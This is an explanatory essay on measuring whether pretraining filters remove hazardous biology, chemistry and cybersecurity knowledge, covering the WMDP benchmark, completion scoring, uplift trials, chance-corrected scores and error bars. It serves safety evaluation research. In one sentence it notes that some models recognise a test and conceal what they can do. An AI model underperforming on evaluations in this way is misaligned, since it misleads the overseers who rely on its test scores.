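# Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks as measures of hazardous-data filtering

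## What a data filter removes and how its effect is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It acquires this ability in pretraining, when developers run it through an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Some knowledge of chemistry makes it easier to predict the next line of a chemistry lecture, so the model learns facts and skills during pretraining, whether or not anyone wants it to. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most developers then add post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them.

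Some of what a model learns could help a person build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in place, and people can get at it with clever prompts or, if they can download the model, with a little retraining. A hazard filter removes text on dangerous subjects from the data before training, in the hope that the model never learns the hazardous information.

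*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a filter in which a classifier (a smaller program that sorts text) gives every document a harmfulness score. The developers discard everything above a threshold and train a new model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first checked documents against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which takes less computation than a classifier. Documents with two or more of the terms were either removed immediately or sent to a classifier. Over 90% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents passed the blocklist, and even the version of the procedure that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation of training.

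To measure a filter's effect, experimenters train two models that are alike except that one had the hazardous text removed from its training data. Removing text also shrinks the data, which could by itself make a model worse at everything. Chen and colleagues therefore drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so that both models were trained on the same number of examples, and O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text when training their filtered models. Any gap on a test (the outcome measure) then reflects the missing text. Public experiments of this kind are rare. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* came under a $476,000 computing contract. Stella Biderman, one of its authors, told Fortune (2025) that the companies that could easily pay such a sum keep their training data private for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

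### Why counting removed documents is not enough

Testing a filter on labelled documents takes much less computation than training a second model, but the result can be a poor guide to what the filtered model will know. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test collection, yet models trained on the filtered data still did better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same subjects. Chen and colleagues graded their classifiers by F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that were hazardous. When they added their best classifier, with an F1 of 0.96, to their filter as a second step, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly.

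They suggest this happened because the labelled documents, which they had produced by having a language model answer exam questions, did not resemble real web pages. Hazardous passages also appear inside harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from English pages that contained occasional French sentences. If a model can learn from so little, the 2% that a filter misses may matter more than the 98% it catches. A model can probably also piece together some hazardous knowledge from ordinary textbooks that no filter would remove.

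When a filter flags a lot of text, most of it may be harmless. In a test collection that included ordinary web pages, 56% of what the blocklist flagged was harmless.

### From a test score to a claim about safety

So experimenters question the trained model and argue from its score. Most use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of several thousand four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its makers, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, state the argument openly: a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They do not claim the converse, since a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps. Written out, the argument runs:

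1. The questions cover the knowledge that the filter targets.
2. A low score shows that the model lacks that knowledge.
3. A model without that knowledge gives an attacker little help.

It is hard for a public exam to cover hazardous knowledge fully, because questions about real weapons would themselves be dangerous to publish. WMDP therefore tests proxy knowledge, which is close to the dangerous kind but was judged safe to publish. A filter could remove the proxy knowledge and leave the dangerous knowledge in the data. This is more likely if the same papers are used both to write the exam questions and to decide what to filter, because the filter then fits the exam better than it fits the hazard.

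A model can score low for reasons other than ignorance. It may misunderstand the exam format, testers may prompt it badly or leave out tools that a determined user would add, and some models recognise a test and conceal what they can do. For such reasons, *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, treats most test scores as lower bounds on ability. Scores can also be so close to the lowest possible value that real differences don't show, which is called the floor effect. Rathi and Radford stopped using question-and-answer tests for their smaller models because even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. A high score can also mislead. *Mask and Cloze* (2022), a paper on language exams, notes that human test takers often find the answer by eliminating the other options, and models can do something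 similar.

The simplest way for an attacker to get around a filtered model's lack of knowledge is to give it the missing text. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and a model with a search tool can fetch such passages itself. The researchers reply that a person who can search for the text gains little from a model that repeats it. That seems right for a bare fact, but less so for a paper that a novice could find but not understand. A model might also help with planning, or with general laboratory technique that no filter targets. Sceptics doubt that the knowledge matters much. Epoch AI, a research group, observes that existing tests arguably fail to measure the physical bottlenecks in making a weapon, so a model could know a great deal and still make little difference. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous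 model could do far more harm than wrongly suspecting a harmless one.

### Five measures, from the exam to the laboratory

Suppose a developer wanted a model that knew nothing about beekeeping. The developer could test for this in the following ways, ordered from least to most like real use.

A multiple-choice test gives the model a question and four lettered options. For example, a question might ask what a beekeeper uses to calm a hive before opening it, with the options (A) smoke, (B) ice water, (C) loud music and (D) a bright lamp. The model's answer is the letter it assigns the highest probability. A model trained on no text about bees might still rule out loud music.

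Completion scoring, also called cloze evaluation, gives the model the question without the options. The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to "smoke" as the next words, then to "ice water", and so on, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. Answering by elimination becomes much harder because the model never sees the options together. Every extra word lowers an answer's total probability, so testers usually divide by length to avoid penalizing long answers. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes another correction, which subtracts the probability that the model gives to the answer without any question. Some questions don't work in this format, such as those with the option "all of the above", which means nothing without the rest of the list.

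In a free-form task, the model writes an answer, such as instructions for inspecting a hive, and a person or another model grades it. Rathi and Radford had a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. This format almost eliminates lucky guesses, but it introduces errors made by the grader.

Practical or agentic tasks require the model to use tools to complete a job that takes many steps. In cybersecurity, the standard form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string. In a beekeeping version, the model might have to keep a simulated hive alive through the winter.

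Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models, over 39 four-hour sessions. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model. Such trials still only approximate real misuse, because researchers cannot recruit terrorists, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, points out, and so have to assume which traits of the user matter.

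| Measure | Cost | Speed | Reliability of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Over $200,000 to write WMDP; very little to rerun | Usually minutes to hours per model | Exact: the letter matches the key or it does not |
| Completion scoring | Little extra if the questions already exist | Similar, with one calculation per option | Exact, but the choice of length correction can change the result |
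| Free-form answers | Questions, a marking guide and a grader for every answer | Hours with a model as grader, far longer with experts | Depends on the grader, whom someone has to check |
| Practical tasks | Test systems to build and maintain, and many steps of computation per attempt | Often hours per task | Exact where a hidden string proves success; otherwise a matter of judgement |
| Trials with people | $1.9 million for the trial by Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of sessions, over a year with preparation | Good with blind assessors, but few participants leave wide uncertainty |

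The price gap between benchmarks and trials is smaller than SecureBio's estimates suggest, which are tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a new benchmark and millions for a well-powered trial. An organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), compares the trial's $1.9 million cost with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a collection of biology questions. The main difference is that a finished benchmark can be reused on every new model for a small fraction of its original cost, whereas developers launched four new frontier models while that one trial was under way. A trial of a hazard filter would also need two models that are identical except for the filtering, and the unfiltered one would have to be good enough to be worth consulting.

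### Two formulas

With four options, random guessing yields 25% on average, the chance level. An accuracy of 40% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, and comparisons between models have to start from 25%, not from zero. Chen and colleagues do this with what can be called the share of above-chance accuracy kept:

share kept = (filtered − 0.25) / (unfiltered − 0.25)

Here "filtered" and "unfiltered" stand for the two models' accuracies. A value of 1 means the filter did not change accuracy, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing.

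The know-or-guess model gives this number an interpretation. It assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the others, getting a quarter of those right:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Solving for *k* gives (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75, the same rescaling that Qian and colleagues use to compare tests with different chance levels. Dividing the filtered model's *k* by the unfiltered model's cancels the 0.75 and leaves the share kept. If the assumption holds, the share kept is the number of questions the filtered model can answer without guessing, divided by the number the unfiltered model can.

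For example, the unfiltered model might answer 140 of 200 beekeeping questions correctly (70%), and the filtered model 80 (40%). The formula gives *k* = 0.6 for the unfiltered model, which means 120 answers from knowledge and 20 correct guesses on the other 80 questions. For the filtered model, *k* = 0.2, which means 40 answers from knowledge and 40 correct guesses on the other 160. The share kept is 0.15/0.45, or one third.

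Now suppose the filtered model knows none of the answers but can rule out two implausible options on 120 of the questions. It guesses between the remaining two and gets 60 right, then guesses blindly on the last 80 questions and gets 20 right. The total is again 80, so the formula still gives one fifth as the share of the material it knows, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the accuracy figure.

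The share kept also becomes unstable when the unfiltered model is weak. In the example, a change of one percentage point in the filtered model's score moves the share by about two points. If the unfiltered model had scored only 30%, the same change would move the share by twenty points.

### Why experimenters choose multiple choice

Most published filtering experiments still rely on multiple-choice questions, mainly because of the kind of model they produce. Training from scratch is expensive, so experimenters train small models and often stop at the base model, which has not learned to hold a conversation. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of an answer. Multiple choice avoids this problem because experimenters can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, notes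 that written answers, mathematics and coding tend to give less useful signals for small base models and early in training. O'Brien and colleagues skipped conversational training because their tests did not require it.

The lettered format does not entirely suit such models either. Qian and colleagues compared formats on 13 Finnish and Norwegian models of two billion parameters each and found that lettered multiple choice was the least informative format and completion scoring was the most informative. The gap was narrower on three models of seven to nine billion parameters. The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters, just below that range.

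Automatic grading matters because a filtering study usually needs more than one score per model. O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their models on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps to see whether the knowledge came back, and tested them along the way. Paying experts to mark written answers at every stage would have been impractical. Li and colleagues chose four-option questions so that other researchers could rerun the test without their help.

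A free-form test on a real hazard can itself produce dangerous text, because it needs a marking guide that spells out the correct answer and it records the model's best attempts at one. In a multiple-choice test, the model only gives a letter. Rathi and Radford could collect written answers freely because they filtered out medicine, a harmless substitute for a hazardous subject. Their models were also large enough to learn it.

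## The WMDP questions and the text a filter removes

A low WMDP score is evidence that a filter worked only if the questions cover what the developers wanted to remove. That depends largely on choices Li and colleagues made in 2024 with a different technique in mind. They wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge and a common test for unlearning, which means adjusting a finished model so that it loses certain knowledge. Unlearning researchers still use the questions this way, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). Researchers who study filters also want a model that lacks certain knowledge, so they adopted the test.

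### Who wrote the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled a consortium of academics, technical consultants and companies to write the WMDP questions. Its members began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

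| Subject | Questions | Stages the questions follow | Paired text to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Planning, design, laboratory work, testing | Research papers, including those behind the questions |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Scouting a target, finding a weakness, breaking in, staying in | Passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining materials, synthesis, purification, transport, use | None |

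The questions are spread unevenly over these stages. More than 1,200 of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing to attack them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest part of most attacks, and only 20 concern scouting. In biology, only the questions on historical cases cover releasing an agent, because Li and colleagues thought adding more would be too sensitive.

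Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science, which a model should keep, and the highest is instructions for a weapon. WMDP's proxy knowledge comes from the specialised level in between, and they describe it as precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. If the dangerous knowledge were how to steal beehives, a proxy test might ask how to strap a hive shut for transport, which is a component of the theft, or how beekeepers brand their hives to deter thieves, which is a neighbouring subject. The hope is that a model that fails these questions would also fail questions that are too dangerous to publish.

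Li and colleagues dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two further experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls. Li and colleagues announced the first release with 4,157 questions, and some later papers still give that number instead of the final 3,668.

### The paired text

An unlearning method needs examples of what the model should forget, so Li and colleagues published text to go with the questions. For biology, they collected papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, including the papers the experts had used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for attack-related terms, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive methods, and kept the passages that scored 9 or more. They published no such text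 for chemistry because they doubted that the benefit of unlearning it would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities.

A developer can use the same text to train a filter. In biology, the question writers worked from the same papers, so the filter may match the questions better than it matches the hazardous knowledge they are meant to test. In cybersecurity, the text and the questions came from separate sources and may have little to do with each other, so the filter may miss material that the questions cover.

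In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) measured how well the WMDP questions match the text paired with them. Their unlearning method, which works on the specific facts stated in a text, had lowered cybersecurity scores by only three to five percentage points. To find out why, they took the correct answer to each question, discarded common words and words shorter than seven characters, and searched the paired text for the rest. A single match anywhere in the collection was enough to count the question as matched. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

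They then read the first five cybersecurity questions that had a match, and four of the matches were accidental. An answer about special characters in passwords matched the word "specially" in a passage about graphics memory. Another answer, about memory addresses, matched a passage about network card addresses. In the one real match, the text explained how to set up one kind of connection in an attack tool and the question was about another kind, so a model could have worked out the answer by analogy.

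From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the text teaches the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One fifth of 46% is about 9%, but the sample is a larger problem. With one real match in five, the true share of matches that are real could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, and the first five questions on a list are not a random sample. The check shows that accidental matches are common but doesn't give a usable estimate of how common they are.

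### What word overlap can and cannot show

Shared words are a poor guide to whether a text teaches the answer to a question, and they can mislead in both directions. Suppose the question is what bees use to seal gaps in a hive, and the answer is propolis. A page about violin varnish that mentions propolis would count as a match, although it says nothing about hives. If the question is instead what calms a hive, and the answer is smoke, a beekeeping manual that explains this would not count, because the search ignores words as short as "smoke". Hu and colleagues treat the 46% as an upper bound on what the text could teach, but it isn't a strict one, because the search misses answers made up of short words and answers that the text expresses differently.

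The same caution applies to the biology figure. Biology answers tend to contain long technical terms, and a large collection of biology papers will contain most of those terms somewhere. When Hu and colleagues searched for words from the questions instead of the answers, they found matches for 100% of the biology questions and 99.9% of the cybersecurity ones, which shows how little a single shared word proves. They did not report reading any of the biology matches. A better reason to think the biology text fits its questions is that the experts wrote the questions from those papers.

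The search is more useful as a warning about cybersecurity. If more than half the answers can't be found in the text, a model must be getting many of them from somewhere else. One of two likely explanations is that the text is poor. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, another unlearning study, Easley and Farquhar (2025) found that many of the documents were copies of GitHub pages, with at most three useful sentences among the menus and buttons. If poor text is the explanation, a developer with a better collection of hazardous text could build a filter that lowers the score much further.

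The other explanation is that many of the questions test a skill. Li and colleagues classify almost 900 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions as reviewing code or analyzing network traffic. In one of the questions with an accidental match, the model is given a short program and has to work out its output. No document contains that answer, so the model has to trace the program line by line. It could learn to do this from ordinary programming tutorials, which no sensible filter would remove. A filtered model could therefore still score well on these questions even if the filter had removed every attack manual.

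A large fall in the cybersecurity score is therefore hard to interpret too. When Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to the model Zephyr-7B, its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to chance, but its score on an ordinary computer security exam also fell, from 65% to 45%. Some of the apparent success was probably a general loss of competence with computers. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that the cybersecurity questions measure ability in the field as a whole, and they still consider WMDP useful for that purpose.

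Some unlearning researchers avoid the mismatch by fitting the text to the questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) and *RepSelect* (2026) both start from a version of WMDP that excludes duplicates and questions that test skills, then keep only the questions with answers shorter than 60 characters. This leaves 189 biology questions and 298 cybersecurity questions. A language model then writes a few sentences stating each tested fact, and these sentences become the text to forget.

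Writing the text from the exam questions guarantees a match, which is useful for comparing unlearning methods but much less so for evaluating filters. A filter has to find hazardous passages in hundreds of millions of documents that people wrote for other purposes, and text written from the exam can't show whether it does. The shorter list of questions might still be worth borrowing, since a filter has a fair chance of removing a fact but little chance of removing the ability to read code.

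### Harmless questions and the 30% floor

Some WMDP questions test harmless knowledge. Easley and Farquhar had a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions rated by hand and judged 20 of them to be of this kind, such as which command changes a file's permissions or which program compresses a file. Anyone who administers a computer knows these things, and a developer would want the model to know them too.

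A perfectly targeted removal would leave those 20 answers alone, so the model should end up above 25%. Easley and Farquhar worked out by how much for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google that scored 58% before unlearning. On the 108 dangerous questions, a model that has lost the knowledge can only guess, and gets 27 right on average. On the 20 harmless ones, they assumed that it still scores 58%, which gives 11.6 right answers:

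(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

They call this assumption conservative because the harmless questions are mostly basic, and the model probably does better on them than on the rest. If it answered all 20 correctly, the total would be 47 out of 128, or 37%. Perfect removal should therefore leave the model between 30% and 37%. Their method ended at 37%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that it targeted the right knowledge, because they had set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%.

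The same correction applies to the share of above-chance accuracy kept. If the unfiltered score is 58%, the share kept is about 0.16 for a filtered score of 30% and about 0.36 for a filtered score of 37%. Even if the filter missed nothing, a reader who expects a perfect filter to reach zero would conclude that it had missed about 16% to 36% of the hazardous knowledge.

The floor moves with the model. If *h* is the share of harmless questions and *a* is the model's accuracy on them, a perfect removal leaves

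accuracy = 0.25 + *h* × (*a* − 0.25)

A weak model that gets only 40% of the harmless questions right would end at about 27%, so the correction is small for some of the models that filtering researchers can afford to train. These researchers also don't have to assume a value for *a*, because they can measure how well their unfiltered model answers the harmless questions, or score those questions separately.

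The 20 out of 128 is only a rough estimate. Sampling error alone means the share of harmless questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%. Calling a question harmless is also a judgement, and another rater might well disagree, since most knowledge of computer security helps defenders as well as attackers. WMDP's own categories provide a rough check. Li and colleagues label 271 of the cybersecurity questions (14%) "Background Knowledge", which is close to the 16% in the sample, although a background question is not necessarily harmless.

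The estimate covers only cybersecurity. The share in biology may be lower, because Li and colleagues argue that biology contains more knowledge useful mainly for attack. In both subjects, the calculation assumes that a model without the knowledge does no better than chance on the dangerous questions. This assumption is too strict where the wrong options are easy to rule out.

### Dangerous knowledge that no question covers

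Harmless questions make a good filter look worse than it is, while a poor filter can go unnoticed if the model keeps dangerous knowledge that none of the questions test. Reading the questions, as Easley and Farquhar did, gives some idea of how many are harmless, but not of how much dangerous knowledge the questions leave out.

The multiple-choice format accounts for some of what WMDP leaves out. A four-option question usually tests one fact or one short piece of reasoning. Making a weapon also requires hands-on technique, most of which people learn by doing, and knowing which step comes next and what to do when a step fails. WMDP includes some questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, but choosing the right explanation for a failure from four options is easier than noticing at the bench that something has gone wrong. Separate questions also can't show whether a model can put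 twenty steps in order. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the format may miss hazards that appear only when a model carries out a whole task.

Other omissions are deliberate, such as the most sensitive questions and most material on release. The list is also fixed, so it can't cover attack methods that appeared after 2024.

Li and colleagues defend using a public proxy partly because the tests AI companies run in private cover only a few specific routes to a weapon, so a model that fails them might still help with another route. WMDP's few thousand questions across three fields cover a wider range, and outsiders can use them to compare methods. This is a good answer to the criticism that WMDP's coverage of facts is shallow, but it doesn't address technique or the order of steps, which a private test of a complete task could examine.

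The WMDP paper also tests whether the benchmark is a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. The test used 122 biology questions removed from it as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is the most direct evidence that the public questions can stand in for the dangerous ones, and it is relevant to the concern that a model might lose the proxy knowledge but keep the more dangerous knowledge.

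The result may not apply to filters, though. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues used also reduced Zephyr-7B's score on an ordinary virology exam from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance. A method that removes knowledge of introductory virology will also remove the knowledge needed for the withheld questions, however loosely they are related to the public ones. A filter that removes some documents and keeps others could much more easily affect the two sets of questions differently. Checking this would require giving the 122 withheld questions to a filtered and an unfiltered model. The withheld questions have the same four-option format as the public ones, so they also leave out technique and the order of steps.

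Li and colleagues treat an attack as needing several components, so they could argue that a model that knows none of them has no steps to put in order. This argument is persuasive when a filter removes nearly everything. It is less persuasive when the model still knows a third of the components and the user can look up the others, because the model's main contribution might then be planning how to put them together.

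Li and colleagues respond to the objection that physical bottlenecks matter more than knowledge. They argue that automated laboratories and outsourcing may ease the bottlenecks in future, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. They add that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if the bottlenecks remain. These are reasons to test knowledge, but they don't show that the 1,273 biology questions test the right knowledge.

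The WMDP Benchmark answers the concern about harmless questions by saying that it mainly tests offensive knowledge, so that unlearning would do little damage to legitimate work. The 20 questions in the sample suggest that this did not fully succeed in cybersecurity, and the paper itself says that biology is the better subject for removal. WMDP's strongest point here is that it is public. Easley and Farquhar could read the questions, count the harmless ones and correct the floor, which outsiders cannot do with a company's private test.

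Li and colleagues suggest that a high WMDP score could be a reason to examine a model more closely, for example by having biosecurity experts probe it. In a filtering experiment, researchers instead take a low score as reassurance. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety" for a model that has been through unlearning, and the questions have the same gaps for a model trained on filtered data.

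## Anthropic's filtering experiment: accuracy a few points above chance

A low score after filtering is also weak evidence if the unfiltered model scored almost as low. In the experiment that Chen and colleagues published in August 2025, the unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing would have given 25%.

Anthropic tried six ways of detecting hazardous documents. The cheapest searched for names on a list. Another compared an ordinary language model with one specialised in hazardous text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model prompted with written rules, was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running it over all the training data would have cost too much, so Anthropic used a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, which reached 0.94.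 It then trained pairs of models from scratch at several thresholds and based its headline result on one of them.

Anthropic's researchers used WMDP as the test of harm. To check that the filter spared useful abilities, they also tested the models on mathematics, prose, code and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and looked separately at MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which an overly aggressive filter would damage first. For prose and code they used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and converted it to a score of 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity). A score of 1 again means no change, and a 5% rise in perplexity gives 0.95.

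At the chosen threshold, none of these tests showed a significant drop. But the post gives the results only relative to the unfiltered model, so a reader can't tell how far that model's scores could have fallen. A model that gets 34% on WMDP may not be far above chance on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions either. If so, an unchanged score is weak evidence that the filter preserves knowledge of useful science.

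### From 2.9 points to 33%

The fall from 33.7% to 30.8% is 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the unfiltered model's score. Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33% reduction relative to chance, because only 8.7 points of the unfiltered score lay above 25%:

share kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Anthropic's researchers state the 25% baseline, but it's easily left out when others describe the result. Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, writes that the filtering "reduces harmful capabilities by 33%", which could suggest that the model now fails at a third of the dangerous tasks it used to be able to do.

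The know-or-guess formula estimates that the unfiltered model knew the answers to 11.6% of the questions (0.087/0.75) and the filtered model knew 7.7% (0.058/0.75). That is a fall of about a third, but only about four percentage points, because the unfiltered model knew few of the answers to begin with.

The figure also depends heavily on the floor, the score a model would get if it knew none of the answers. If such a model would still get 28% by ruling out implausible options, the unfiltered model was only 5.7 points above the floor, and the fall of 2.9 points is a 51% reduction. With a floor of 30%, it is a 78% reduction. For a model that scored 70% before filtering, moving the floor by three points would hardly change the figure.

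### What the ±0.4 covers

Chen and colleagues give both scores with a margin of ±0.4 points. That is only about 1% of 33.7, but subtracting the chance level leaves the margin unchanged while shrinking the number it applies to, so it is 5% of 8.7 and 7% of 5.8. If the two errors are independent, they combine like this:

error in the share kept ≈ 0.67 × √((0.4/5.8)² + (0.4/8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

The reduction is therefore 33% ± 5.5 percentage points, but the post does not define the ±. If it is a standard error, a measure of how much a result typically varies by chance, the 95% range is roughly 22% to 44%. If it is already a 95% range, the reduction is between about 28% and 39%.

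The 0.4-point margin is too small to be the ordinary sampling error of one pass through WMDP. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.8 points for 33.7% on all 3,668 questions. A standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions.

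The ±0.4 may describe how much the score varied over repeated runs, for example with different solved examples in the prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Running the same questions again can't reveal the second kind. That noise matters for a filter because WMDP only stands in for a much larger body of hazardous knowledge, unlike a driving test with a published question list, where the questions themselves are what people need to know.

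There is a further uncertainty about the number of questions. The post says only that the questions came from WMDP, but it labels the results as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, which suggests that the cybersecurity questions were left out. That would leave 1,681. (If the cybersecurity questions were included, more than half of the test was on a subject the filter didn't target.)

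| Questions used | Standard error of one score | Of the difference, if the scores are independent | Of the difference, by Wang's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,668 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Biology and chemistry, 1,681 | 1.2 points | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |

The last column accounts for both models answering the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so some of the random error cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang found that on many tests the error of the difference is about as large as the error of a single score. That rule may understate the error here, because two models that are mostly guessing are less likely to get the same questions right. The true error probably lies between the two columns.

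By convention, a difference counts as significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. The 2.9-point fall is more than three times its standard error in the most favourable case in the table and 1.8 times in the least favourable, so the filter probably did lower the score. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even with all 3,668 questions, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 10% to 50% if the scores are treated as independent.

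The true range may be wider still, because the formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage. WMDP's biology questions came from research papers, and several questions based on the same paper would have a similar but probably smaller effect.

### Ranking filters within nine points

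Chen and colleagues also used these scores to choose between three filters: the small classifier alone, the small classifier with the list of names, and the small classifier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. Adding the names did not consistently improve the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the better classifier on labelled documents, but the model trained with it added to the filter scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering.

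The filter may well have failed because, as they suggest, the labelled documents were unlike real web pages. The design of the second step may have contributed too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so it presumably checked only the documents that the small classifier had flagged. In that case, it could clear flagged documents but not catch any that the classifier had missed, so more hazardous text would have stayed in the data.

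Neither explanation accounts for a score above the unfiltered model's, but chance easily could. If a filter had no effect, the filtered model would score higher about half the time. The post plots results for several thresholds, but if they are all compared with the same unfiltered model, several higher scores are not independent evidence against chance. If the unfiltered model happened to score slightly low, every filter would look less effective than it was.

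A useless filter and a perfect one are 8.7 points apart on this test. By Wang's rule, two filtered models must differ by about 1.5 points on all of WMDP, or 2.3 points on the biology and chemistry questions alone, for the difference to be significant. Those thresholds are about a sixth and a quarter of the range. The test can distinguish a good filter from a useless one, but usually not two reasonably good filters from each other, so the list of names might have helped a little or not at all.

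Training also adds noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model from a single training run. Accuracy on a set of school science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points. A fall of 2.9 points between two single models is not much larger.

Using the same scores to choose the filter and threshold and to report the main result also tends to make that result look better than it is, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck. Choosing them on half of the questions and reporting scores on the other half would avoid this, but each half would have a larger sampling error.

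### Why a model scores near chance

The obvious reason for a score near 25% is that the model hasn't learned the answers. Small models store less knowledge than large ones, and specialised virology or chemistry makes up a tiny part of their training data. The model may also have learned the answers but be unable to handle the multiple-choice format. It has to find the right option and then connect that option to its letter, a step that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls symbol binding. A model that would complete "beekeepers calm a hive with" correctly may still fail to produce the letter A when "smoke" is option A.

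*OLMES* tracked this in a seven-billion-parameter model during training. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model's score on lettered MMLU questions stayed at chance, while completion scoring on the same questions already showed that it was learning the material. Then it learned the lettered format, and the lettered score became the more informative of the two. The paper also compared 15 finished models on a harder set of school science questions. The eight weakest scored near chance with letters and above chance with completion scoring. All of these tests included five solved examples in the prompt, so showing a model the format does not always fix the problem.

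The know-or-guess formula can be extended to cover this. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers, but manages to give the right letter for only a share *b* of those and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × *k* × *b*

If *b* = 1, Chen and colleagues' two models had learned 11.6% and 7.7% of the answers; if *b* = 0.5, they had learned 23% and 15%. As long as filtering doesn't affect *b*, it cancels out of the share kept, and the reduction is 33% in both cases. But a lower *b* makes the low scores themselves less reassuring, because a person who asks the model a question in ordinary words doesn't need it to produce a letter.

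A filter could also change *b*, for example by removing many pages laid out as exam questions, and that would look like a loss of knowledge. The MMLU results are evidence against this, since MMLU has the same format and showed no significant drop. The post gives no parameter count, only "medium model size", and no completion scores, so it is unclear how much of the low WMDP score comes from ignorance and how much from the format.

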